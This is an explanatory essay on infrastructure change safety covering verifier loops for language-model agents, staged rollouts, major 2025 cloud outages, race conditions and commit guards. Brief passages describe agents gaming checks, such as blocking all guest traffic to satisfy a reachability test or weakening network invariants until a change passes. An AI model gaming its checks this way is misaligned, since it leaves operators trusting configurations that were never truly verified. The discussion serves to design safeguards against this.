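Technicians also had little warning from experience, having installed the same kind of device 68 times without trouble. If each installation had an independent 4% chance of failing, 68 successes in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The failed attempt to install the device at El Dorado on 21 October was a better warning. An automated installer, or an agent, could treat a failed configuration as a reason to stop and ask for help.

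### Language models with a verifier in the loop

A verifier's counterexamples can guide a language model as well as an engineer. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a typical loop:

1. The agent proposes a configuration for a given network layout.
2. A separate program builds a test network, applies the configuration and checks it.
3. The program returns a pass or a report, for example that two routers have not connected or that one host cannot reach another.
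4. The agent turns each failure into an instruction for its next attempt, such as a missing neighbour definition, and tries again until the configuration passes.

The loop makes the result more reliable only for the properties it checks. An agent told that "guest SSH reaches the internet" can clear the message by blocking all guest traffic. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026), which tests how well models repair faulty configurations, therefore takes its requirements from outside the model. It uses Batfish and a method that extracts specifications from a working reference network, and judges each repair against those specifications. Their weakness is that they include whatever the reference network does, intended or not.

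Letting a language model write the invariants is riskier, because a network invariant is itself the requirement being checked. If an agent leaves out "all other routes stay the same", the verifier cannot detect the omission. In software, by contrast, a verifier can help correct a model's loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a program repeats a step. A loop invariant is a step in a proof of some other requirement, so if it is wrong or too weak, the proof fails and the verifier reports it. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) tested models on writing loop invariants and on repairing their failed attempts using the verifier's error messages. An agent that is free to edit network invariants could also weaken them until its change passes, so it matters who controls the checks.

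Agents can also help build the verifiers. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026), a coding agent added three routing features to a verifier of about 3,000 lines. Whenever the verifier's answer for a test network differed from that of a trusted reference (either Batfish or a set of emulated routers), the agent revised the verifier. A second agent read the new code and wrote harder tests.

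Six runs with two models cost between $19 and $42 each, and all six ended with every test passing. A smaller model failed at all three tasks. The comparison with a reference was essential. The agents first implemented one feature according to the published standard, but the software compared routes in a different order, which they discovered only because tests failed.

This could greatly reduce the work that has kept verifiers out of most networks, but it does not prove the resulting verifier correct. In most runs, a version that had passed all the existing tests failed some of the new ones, and the process ended when the second agent could produce no more tests. For two of the three features, the reference was Batfish, so any mistake in Batfish's model could carry over to the new one. The tests also did not measure speed. On a network of 18 routers, one model's version answered a question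 about link failures in 0.16 seconds, while the other's had not finished after 20 minutes. When the researchers told the agent that its code also had to scale, it reduced the time to 0.4 seconds without failing any tests.

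## Staged rollout and the failures it misses

A change can pass every check and still fail, so operators also try it on the live system, starting with a part small enough that a failure there does little harm. This method, called a staged rollout, limits the blast radius, which is the share of users or machines that a faulty change can harm. It doesn't protect the first machines that receive the change.

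### From a canary to the whole fleet

Suppose an operator wants to install a new version of a program on a fleet of 30,000 hosts, the machines that run its service. A typical rollout has five steps:

1. The deployment system installs the new version on 300 hosts, the canary.
2. It waits for problems to appear. Engineers call this the bake time.
3. It compares crashes, errors and response times on the canary with those on hosts that still run the old version.
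4. If the canary is healthy, the system extends the change to the rest of a zone (a group of machines with its own power and network connections), then to the other zones of the region, and then to more regions in growing batches. It waits and compares again after each expansion.
5. If health drops below a set limit at any stage, the system stops the rollout and often restores the old version.

The comparison between two stages is called a health gate. It is difficult because some hosts are always failing for reasons unrelated to the change. If 1% of hosts normally have a fault in any given hour, a canary of 300 hosts will have about three. A change that doubles the fault rate raises the average to six, but six or more faults will also occur by chance during about 8% of harmless changes. With 3,000 hosts, the same doubling would raise the count from about 30 to about 60, which would almost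 never happen by chance.

A staged rollout also deliberately prolongs the transient state. Old and new versions run side by side, and must remain compatible, until the last stage is complete. A rollout of Microsoft's Azure Front Door software takes two to three weeks.

### How Gandalf decides which rollout to stop

When several rollouts run at once, the operator also has to know which one caused a fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day at the time, and about 45% of its clusters received several on the same day. Each change passes through three early environments (stage, canary and pilot), then a lightly used region, a busier one, half of the region pairs and finally the other half.

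Gandalf analyses faults at two speeds. The fast analysis uses only data from the hour before and the hour after each update on each host, and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slow analysis covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Azure needs both because most catastrophic problems appear within an hour, but some defects cause no sudden rise in faults. In one case, Gandalf detected the problem more than 32 hours after the deployment.

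The analysis works as follows:

1. Gandalf groups similar error messages into fault types and predicts how often each should occur, based on the past 30 days. It flags a type whose count differs from the prediction by more than four standard deviations.
2. Each fault votes for every component that Azure updated on that host before the fault, and vetoes every component that it updated there afterwards.
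3. Gandalf adds up the votes and vetoes from all hosts and gives each component a score.
4. It dismisses a component if too few of the hosts with the fault had received the update.
5. It blames the component with the highest score, giving less weight to older rollouts.
6. A classifier, trained on past cases, considers how many clusters, hosts and customers the fault affects, and decides whether to stop the rollout.

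The score in step 3 is

S = Σ wᵢ log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)).

Pᵢ is the number of votes within the i-th time window after the update, wᵢ is the weight of that window, and B is the number of vetoes in the 72 hours before the update. The windows are 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since the update. The shortest window has the largest weight. A window counts only if its votes outnumber the vetoes.

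Suppose components X and Y each have 40 votes in the first window, but X has 3 vetoes and Y has 35. The fraction for X is 38/4, or 9.5, which has a positive logarithm, while the fraction for Y is 6/36, which has a negative one. Most of the faults were already occurring before Y was deployed, so X is the better suspect.

Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in components that run alongside customers' virtual machines. Its alarms were right 92.4% of the time, and no faulty rollout of these components caused a high-impact outage. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production. Fleet-wide rollouts also took less than half as long, because engineers no longer had to clear each alarm by email.

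Gandalf monitored more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. Li and colleagues give its recall as 99.8%, but recall normally means the share of real problems caught, which here is 37 out of 39, or about 95%. The higher figure matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf didn't miss a problem.

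One of the two misses happened because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty component produced a general timeout message that didn't identify the error. Gandalf could also attribute a failure to the wrong rollout. One faulty update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate fault. An operating system update later failed because it needed that folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the operating system.

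People can override the gate, sometimes wrongly. During an update to the service that handles requests for computing resources, another component began to fail, and Gandalf stopped the rollout. The team considered the failures unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the rollout again in the pilot regions. The team then investigated more thoroughly and found that its update had caused the failures.

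### What a clean canary proves

If none of n canary hosts fails, how high could the failure rate still be? Suppose each host fails independently with probability p. The chance that all n stay healthy is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

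p ≈ 3/n.

If a change causes no failures on the first 300 hosts, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of hosts tested. At a rate of 1%, a fleet of 30,000 would have about 300 failures.

| Clean canary hosts | Failure rate still possible | Failures in a fleet of 30,000 |
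|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |

The canary would have to include the whole fleet to bring the limit down to three failures. A canary can therefore rule out a defect that breaks many hosts, but not one that breaks a few.

The bound also applies only to the period the operator watched. If 300 hosts run cleanly for one hour, the failure rate could still be 1% per hour, or 300 failures an hour across the fleet. A memory leak that crashes each host after two days would cause no failures in the first hour, no matter how many hosts were in the canary.

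The more serious problem is the assumption that canary hosts are as likely to fail as the rest. Suppose 5% of the fleet, or 1,500 hosts, use an older type of processor on which the new version always crashes. If the canary contains no such hosts, it will show none of these crashes, and the rollout will go on to break all 1,500, even though the formula gives a limit of 300. Making the canary ten times larger won't help if the operator draws it from the same newer machines.

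Choosing the 300 hosts at random from the whole fleet would solve this problem, because the chance of missing every older machine would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. But random selection works only if some hosts already meet the condition that triggers the defect. When the trigger is an input nobody has sent yet, or a cleanup step that runs later, the defect cannot appear on any host during the wait. Each of the three large outages of 2025 described below involved a trigger that the rollout missed in this way.

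### Google Cloud: code that no stage had run

On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within its quota. Google introduced the code region by region, and no region had any trouble. But the new code ran only when Service Control encountered a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. The code therefore never ran during the two weeks of healthy operation, so those weeks gave no evidence that it was safe.

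Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the 12 June incident. Google had rolled out Service Control's new code in stages, but not the policy data that activated it. At about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted around the world.

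Google's engineers began to investigate within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. An off switch for the new code was ready about 25 minutes after the crashes began, and Google had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region, the programs all restarted at once and overloaded the database they depended on, because they didn't wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying. Engineers had to limit the restarts, and Service Control there took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. The outage also disabled Google's status page, so the company didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

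Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to put new code in critical programs behind feature flags, which leave the code off until engineers enable it region by region. Google believes a flag would have exposed this defect in its test environment. It also promised to copy global data in stages, even where the business needs almost instant consistency, and to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks fails. Letting requests through keeps the service running, but a broken quota check then no longer limits anyone.

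### Azure Front Door: a crash after the health check

Front Door runs at more than 210 sites and applies settings that customers choose, such as which server receives their traffic. Customers expect these settings to take effect quickly, so a change used to reach every site within five to ten minutes. The change still passed through a pre-canary stage, a canary and expanding waves, and each health gate also rechecked the earlier stages.

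In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain how a change passed all of these gates on 29 October 2025. Customer changes processed by two versions of the control software produced incompatible data. Each server loaded the new configuration and confirmed that it was ready. It then had to wait for the last request that depended on the old configuration to finish before freeing the memory that configuration used. A bug in how the server tracked what was still in use made it crash at this step, after the change had reached every site.

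The rollout had also replaced the snapshot of the last known good configuration. Front Door updated this snapshot whenever a rollout finished successfully, so automatic rollback pointed to the faulty configuration.

A health gate can catch a delayed failure only if the delay is shorter than the remaining rollout. At Front Door, at most ten minutes of rollout remained, even for the first stage. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Information* (2025), the disruption lasted from 15:45 UTC on 29 October to 00:05 the next day.

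Restarting the servers took much of that time. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second defect made the recovery process discard each server's local store of processed configurations. The servers had to reprocess the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, which took about four and a half hours.

Microsoft blocked customer changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. Servers now finish all configuration work before they report success, so a fault of this kind should appear within ten seconds at each stage. The rollout also has more stages, with longer waits between them. Each server has a "Food Taster", a separate process that handles no customer traffic and loads every new configuration first. If the Food Taster crashes, the rest of the server never receives the configuration. In a January 2026 drill, engineers injected a faulty configuration,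 and the system halted the update in about five seconds without affecting traffic.

These safeguards made changes slower. Worldwide propagation rose to about 45 minutes, and Microsoft had reduced it to about 20 by March 2026.

In an incident three weeks before the October outage, the protection system correctly blocked a faulty configuration. Engineers then bypassed the system while cleaning up the blocked data by hand, and the data spread beyond the canary sites. Microsoft now requires cleanup work to pass through the same gates as any other change.

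A health signal can also be wrong in simpler ways. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update on 30 September 2026 to gateways that connect customers' own networks to Azure. The gateways come in pairs so that one can work while the other restarts. But the system marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its routes, and the rollout moved on to the other gateway in the pair. Some customers lost their connection because neither gateway had any routes. About half an hour later, the gateways fell back to their stored configurations.

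The rollout was also no longer staged. Azure had temporarily paused the updates, and when the pause expired, many resumed within a short time and overloaded the service from which the gateways fetch their configurations. Microsoft planned to stage resumed updates by October 2026 and to correct the health check by March 2027.

The opposite error had prolonged an outage of Azure's AI services the day before. A health check required each program to reach a database. When the network ran out of connections, the system restarted programs that were working except for the missing connection, which left fewer to serve requests.

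### Cloudflare: a file that went everywhere at once

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it considers. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network at once so that the model could keep up with new attacks.

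Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change gave the query that generates the feature file access to a second set of tables, so the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. Websites began to return errors at about 11:20.

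Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change to one part of the database at a time. This limited how far the change spread within the database, but not how far the file it produced spread. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Engineers first suspected an attack, and Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time, though it ran on separate infrastructure.

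At 14:24 they stopped the creation of new files. They then distributed an old file by hand and restarted the software, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for another 50 minutes, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Cloudflare already had a careful process for releasing new software. Each team defines the measurements that show whether a release is working, the stages of the rollout, and what to do if a stage fails. Releases go first to Cloudflare's employees, then to free users, and then to growing shares of other customers. If a measurement becomes abnormal, the system automatically reverts the release.

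Cloudflare (2026) describes the remedy, a system called Snapstone that packages a data file or a setting and releases it in stages too, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Software that receives an unreadable file should now keep using the old one or, if there is none, let traffic through with less protection. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the copy for free users first.

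Cloudflare completed this programme in April 2026 and expects that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, since the fault appeared as soon as a server loaded the file. A delayed crash like the one at Front Door would be harder to catch. The programme also caused an outage in February 2026, when a cleanup job withdrew customers' addresses. Tuber and Trumic acknowledge that the job was part of the programme. It ran gradually but had no health gate to stop it.

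### When waiting is also dangerous

A slow rollout leaves most of the fleet on the old version, which is a problem if the old version has a security hole. An operator can compare the two risks. Let d be the chance that one more day of waiting will reveal a serious defect in the patch, and L the loss this would prevent. Let r be the chance that attackers will use the hole during that day, and A the loss they would cause. Waiting is worthwhile if

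dL > rA.

Suppose d is 1% and L is $10 million, so waiting is worth $100,000. If r is 0.1% and A is $50 million, the expected loss from attacks is $50,000, and the operator should wait. If attackers become five times as likely to use the hole, that expected loss rises to $250,000, and the operator should hurry.

An urgent fix can also lead engineers to rush changes that are not urgent. In early December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a new setting to protect customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the setting, and nobody needed the tool just then, so engineers turned it off through a system that changes every server within seconds, without a staged rollout. According to the company's report, Cloudflare (2025), this exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. About 28% of the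 web traffic that Cloudflare serves failed for 25 minutes.

AI has increased the pressure to patch quickly, because models find vulnerabilities much faster than before and attackers can use similar models. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Testing 1,400 fixes one at a time in a canary, for a day each, would take almost four years, so an operator has to bundle fixes or test many at the same time.

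A series of US outages in mid-November 2026 raised the question of whether this haste was causing failures. The evidence varies in quality. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collects the causes that the affected organisations gave, while *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee.

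| Who gave the account | Cause | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug delayed transactions involving other banks | Walker |
| United Airlines | A technology problem | Walker |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A flood of network traffic destabilised older equipment | Walker |
| Microsoft | An old defect, heavier traffic and reduced capacity | Walker |
| Senator Warner's spokesperson | Badly implemented patches for flaws found by AI contributed to failures at banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Forlini |
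| Three unnamed people, through *The Washington Sun* | Bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for such flaws had overwhelmed their systems | Stanciuc |

None of the first four accounts mentions a patch for a flaw found by AI. Most of the organisations blamed upgrades that went wrong, which is a broader category. The senator's office is a named source but ran none of the affected systems, and the unnamed people described private conversations. None of these accounts identifies a particular patch or explains how it failed. Rushed patches may well have caused some of the bank and NSA outages, but the operators have not shown this publicly.

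Other experts disagree about the broader pattern. Nikesh Arora, who heads the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes some of the outages to a "deluge of patches". Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, sees a decades-old kind of cascading failure, unconnected to AI. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, when five is typical.

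The Microsoft outage is also a poor example of a rushed rollout, because its defect had stayed hidden for more than three months and a few more days in a canary deployment would not have helped.

### More changes, and more of them at once

Agents can propose and carry out changes faster than engineers, so a fleet will have more rollouts in progress at any time. The extra volume weakens a health gate even if each change is as good as before. If the gate wrongly stops 1% of harmless rollouts, 300 harmless rollouts a day produce three false alarms and 3,000 produce 30. Somebody has to investigate each one, and a team that has seen many false alarms is more likely to bypass a real one, as the team at Azure did.

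Identifying the cause of a fault also becomes harder. Gandalf can separate two rollouts only because they reach different hosts at different times. If an agent always updates components X and Y together, both will receive the same votes for every fault, and timing can't show which one caused it. The agent can avoid this by leaving a gap between the two updates and varying their order from host to host.

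Some changes are harmless separately but fail in combination. Suppose two changes are each tested on a canary of 300 hosts, drawn at random from 30,000. On average, only three hosts will receive both changes, which is too few to give much evidence that the changes are safe together. With 20 rollouts in progress, there are 190 pairs to consider. Cloudflare deployed one of its services more than 50 times in a single week in April 2026, often starting a release before the last one had finished. An operator can reduce the problem by limiting how many rollouts may overlap, or by choosing some hosts to receive several new versions early.

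Agents can also help with diagnosis by reading error messages and recent code changes together, which might have caught the failure that Gandalf missed because of a vague timeout message. But Li and colleagues point out that even if Gandalf could process data instantly, it would still have to wait for enough faults to accumulate. Likewise, an agent that examined every measurement from Front Door within a second would have found healthy servers until the crashes began.

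A better use of an agent's speed is to look for conditions that could trigger a failure but are missing from the canary. Before each expansion, an agent could list which new lines of code have run on the canary. At Google, the list would have shown that the new policy check had never run, and the agent could then have tested the check with a range of policies, including one with blank fields. The agent could also compare the canary with the fleet and report any missing processor type, software version or kind of customer.

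Cloudflare uses agents earlier in the process, to review new code against a set of mandatory rules. One rule forbids a programming shortcut that makes software crash when it meets an unexpected value. The oversized file brought down Cloudflare's network by triggering such a crash. Cloudflare believes the rules would have prevented both of its 2025 outages by blocking the faulty code before release, but it wrote them with those outages in mind, so they offer less protection against new kinds of failure.

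## Acting on stale information, and several operators changing one system

A system can change while an agent is planning and checking a reconfiguration. Suppose an agent reads that link B is healthy, plans to take link A out of service for repair, and acts three minutes later. If B fails before the agent acts, taking A down will cause an outage, even though the plan was correct when the agent made it. This is a check-to-use race, in which the system changes between a check and the action that depends on it.

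The risk grows with the length of the gap. If a fact changes λ times an hour on average, at random moments, the chance that it changes during a gap of t hours is

1 − e^(−λt).

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a language model typically reasons for seconds or minutes, whereas its tools finish in milliseconds. If a fact changes once an hour, an agent that acts three minutes after checking it has about a 5% chance of using outdated information, compared with about one in 360,000 for a script that acts after 10 milliseconds.

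Agents can also destroy one another's work. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a test in which four agents wrote to one shared record under a last-write-wins rule. They silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes merging the check and the action into a single tool call, so that the model cannot pause between them. This makes the gap much shorter, but eliminates it only if the system that holds the data performs both in one step.

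### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a check-to-use race between ordinary programs disrupted much of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. No language model was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the race happened.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS updates these DNS entries automatically when it adds load balancers or when they fail. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers that each endpoint (a name that programs connect to) should use. Three other programs, the Enactors, apply the plans, running independently in separate zones so that updates can continue if one Enactor fails.

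Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the endpoints, which is usually quick. With invented plan numbers, the failure went as follows:

1. Enactor 1 checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in use, and began to apply it.
2. Enactor 1 was unusually slow and had to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
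3. Enactor 2 took plan 150 and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. Enactor 2 started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same time, Enactor 1 reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. It did not repeat its check.
6. The clean-up deleted plan 100, which removed every address from the endpoint.

Deleting a plan that was in use left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a newer plan, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand. Each write to an endpoint was a transaction, so the endpoint always received a whole plan or none of it. This kept two plans from being mixed but could not stop an old plan from replacing a newer one.

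The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* notes that AWS's report doesn't explain why Enactor 1 slowed down. DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an account of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, partly explains the slowdown: the Enactors used a lock that took unusually long to acquire. It also describes a race between three Enactors, whereas AWS's report mentions two.

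The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified the cause within an hour and restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but other services took much longer to recover.

| Service | Main problem | End of disruption, 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Programs could not find its address | 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2, which rents out virtual machines | New machines failed to start or had no working network connection | 1:50 p.m. |
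| Network Load Balancer | Faulty health checks removed working capacity | 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Errors and delays | 2:15 p.m. |

EC2's management software regularly checks in with each physical server to renew a lease, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage, and EC2 cannot place new machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which kept it overloaded even though DynamoDB was working again. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to restrict new work and restart the management hosts, and by 5:28 a.m. they had restored the leases.

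A backlog of network settings then left new machines without connections. The load balancers' health checks tested these machines too early, so the checks failed and the load balancers removed healthy capacity. Virtual machines already running before the outage stayed healthy throughout. *AWS Outage*, from heise online, reports that the outage also disrupted Amazon's Prime streaming and the messaging service Signal.

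AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Either of two rules would probably have prevented the missing address: an endpoint's plan is never replaced with an older one, or the clean-up never deletes a plan that is in use. But a program has to enforce the rule in the same step as the write or deletion, because the result of a separate check can be out of date by the time the program acts on it.

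### Why a lock can fail

A lock can keep two programs from writing at once, but it usually has a time limit, because a program that crashed would otherwise hold it forever. Kleppmann (2016) explains how this limit can cause a failure. If the program that holds the lock pauses for too long, the lock expires and another program acquires it. The paused program may then resume and write even though it no longer holds the lock. An agent that reasons for several minutes before writing could easily make this mistake.

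Checking the lock just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program may pause between the check and the write, and the network can delay the write itself. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

The solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a program acquires the lock. Suppose one program receives 33 and pauses, and another receives 34 and writes. When the first program's delayed write arrives with 33, the storage system rejects it because it has already accepted 34. The plan numbers at AWS could have served the same purpose.

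A fencing token protects only against other programs that use the lock. It would not help the agent in the first example, because a lock cannot prevent link B from failing.

### Three kinds of commit guard

A commit guard checks whether a write's conditions still hold at the moment the write takes effect, and blocks the write if they don't. Several systems already support guarded writes, including DynamoDB and Kubernetes, which is widely used to run software on clusters of machines. Deciding what the guard should check is harder.

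*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is about to promote a data snapshot. The snapshot's record, at version 17, shows that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that policy allows the promotion. The table shows three changes that could happen before the agent writes, and how three guards respond.

| Change before the write | Is promotion still safe? | Global counter | Version check | Condition check |
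|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, and the version becomes 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit updates the record, and the version becomes 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the version stays 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global counter goes up whenever anything in the system changes. The version number goes up only when this record changes. The condition check ignores both numbers and tests the facts that make the promotion safe. In simplified form, it is a single database command:

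`UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 's1' AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false AND policy = 'ALLOWED'`

The database tests the record and changes it in one step. If the validation has failed, no record matches and nothing happens.

Zheng and colleagues tested the guards in a PostgreSQL database on 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. One script proposed the right action for the state it had read, and another changed the data between the read and the write. They tested each guard on 3,520 decisions. In 1,600 the change made the action unsafe, in 1,600 it was harmless, and in 320 the data did not change.

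| Method | Unsafe writes, as a share of all decisions | Harmless races blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% is the share of decisions with a harmful change, so it doesn't estimate how often unguarded agents cause damage. The separate check failed every time because the script always changed the data just after it. When other programs changed the data at random moments instead, at most 0.2% of all attempts with the separate check ended in an unsafe write. In one of these tests, with 16 busy programs, unguarded writes were unsafe in 66% of attempts. A short gap between the check and the write makes the race rare, but an operator who makes many changes will still occasionally make an unsafe write.

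When harmless changes are common, blocking them means agents safely complete far fewer attempts. In a test with 16 other programs, where 70% of those programs' changes were harmless, agents safely completed 78% of their attempts with the condition check, 34% with the version check and 4% with the global counter.

### What the guards let through

A version check compares the record's current version with the one the agent read, but a model may copy that number wrongly. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small models. When the check used the version number in the model's proposal, it let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 44% of its proposals. If a model reads 17 but puts 18 in its proposal, and a failed validation then moves the record to 18, the numbers match and the promotion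 goes ahead despite the failure. There were no unsafe writes when the software running the agent's tools recorded the number, so the check should not rely on the model for it.

The condition check covers only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that were missing from the list, and all five got past it:

- An approval expired before the agent granted a role.
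- Someone promoted a newer snapshot.
- Someone else began to replace the same credential.
- A new job began to use a file that the agent was about to delete.
- The quota ran out before the agent added workers to a job.

The version check and the global counter caught the problems with the role, the snapshot and the credential, because each of these changed the record itself. No guard caught the problems with the file and the quota, because that information was in other tables. A version check may therefore be better when harmless changes are rare, or when nobody is sure the list of conditions is complete.

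The file deletion resembles the clean-up at AWS, and it was difficult to fix. Zheng and colleagues allowed the deletion only if no job was using the file. This check worked if the database had already recorded the new job, but it failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still adding the job when the deletion began. The check became reliable only when both programs had to acquire the same lock first. A safeguard on deletion therefore requires every program that might start using the item to follow the same protocol.

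An agent's response to a blocked write depends on what it is told. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe write in 48% of cases. When they were told which condition had failed and its current value, they retried in 1.6% of cases, which the guard still has to block.

The main experiments used models with around 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current ones, and newer models would probably copy version numbers more reliably. The races were scripted and ran on a single database. The results show how each guard handles each kind of race, but not how common the races are in live infrastructure. A guard also requires a system that can test a condition and write in one step, which many command-line tools for network devices do not offer.

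### Drift between the record and the live system

An agent can also start from a record that has been wrong for weeks. A difference between the live system and its recorded configuration is called drift. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that drift often arises for good reasons. Engineers bypass Terraform to fix an urgent fault, try out different settings or turn on extra logging, and then don't update the Terraform files.

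The next Terraform run may undo changes that engineers make outside Terraform. Suppose an engineer uses the web portal at night to block an attacker's address in a firewall that Terraform manages. The next morning, an agent applies an unrelated edit to the Terraform files. The files still lack the block, so Terraform removes it from the firewall.

Terraform can detect a changed firewall, and a careful agent would notice the removal in the preview. But Terraform doesn't know about resources that someone created by other means. NSync, the system that the paper introduces, finds these in the cloud provider's log of interface calls, which records changes made through any tool. It works as follows:

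1. It discards calls that only read information, along with repeated attempts.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something.
3. A program removes changes that had no lasting effect, such as attaching a disk and then detaching it.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files to match the live system. It uses a read-only report to find remaining differences and revises its edits, without applying anything to the live system.

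The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They compared it with a general-purpose agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | NSync | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 80% | 49% |
| At least one correct result in three attempts | 97% | 71% |

The single-attempt figures are more relevant to most operators, because the researchers could check the three attempts against a known answer, while an operator would have to work out which, if any, was right. The general-purpose agent often relied on Terraform's preview, which proposes to reverse any drift. It sometimes concluded that it should apply the old files, which would have undone the change it was supposed to record.

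NSync is built to keep all drift, so if someone opened a firewall by mistake, it would write the mistake into the official configuration. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish drift worth keeping from drift that should be reversed, so for now a person has to decide.

### Two safe changes that cut off a rack

Two agents can cause an outage even if each has accurate information and follows its instructions. Suppose a rack of servers reaches the rest of the network through switches A and B, either of which is enough to keep it connected. One agent has to upgrade B, and the other has to take A out of service because A is corrupting packets.

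| Time | Upgrade agent | Repair agent | Switches carrying traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads that A and B are working | Reads that A and B are working | A and B |
| 10:03 | Drains B | Is still planning | A |
| 10:04 | Starts the upgrade | Drains A | None |

The invariant is that A or B must be working, so each write needs a check that covers both switches, and the two checks must not run at the same time. A version check on only the switch being changed would not prevent the conflict, because the upgrade agent changes only B's record and the repair agent changes only A's. A separate lock for each switch would fail for the same reason.

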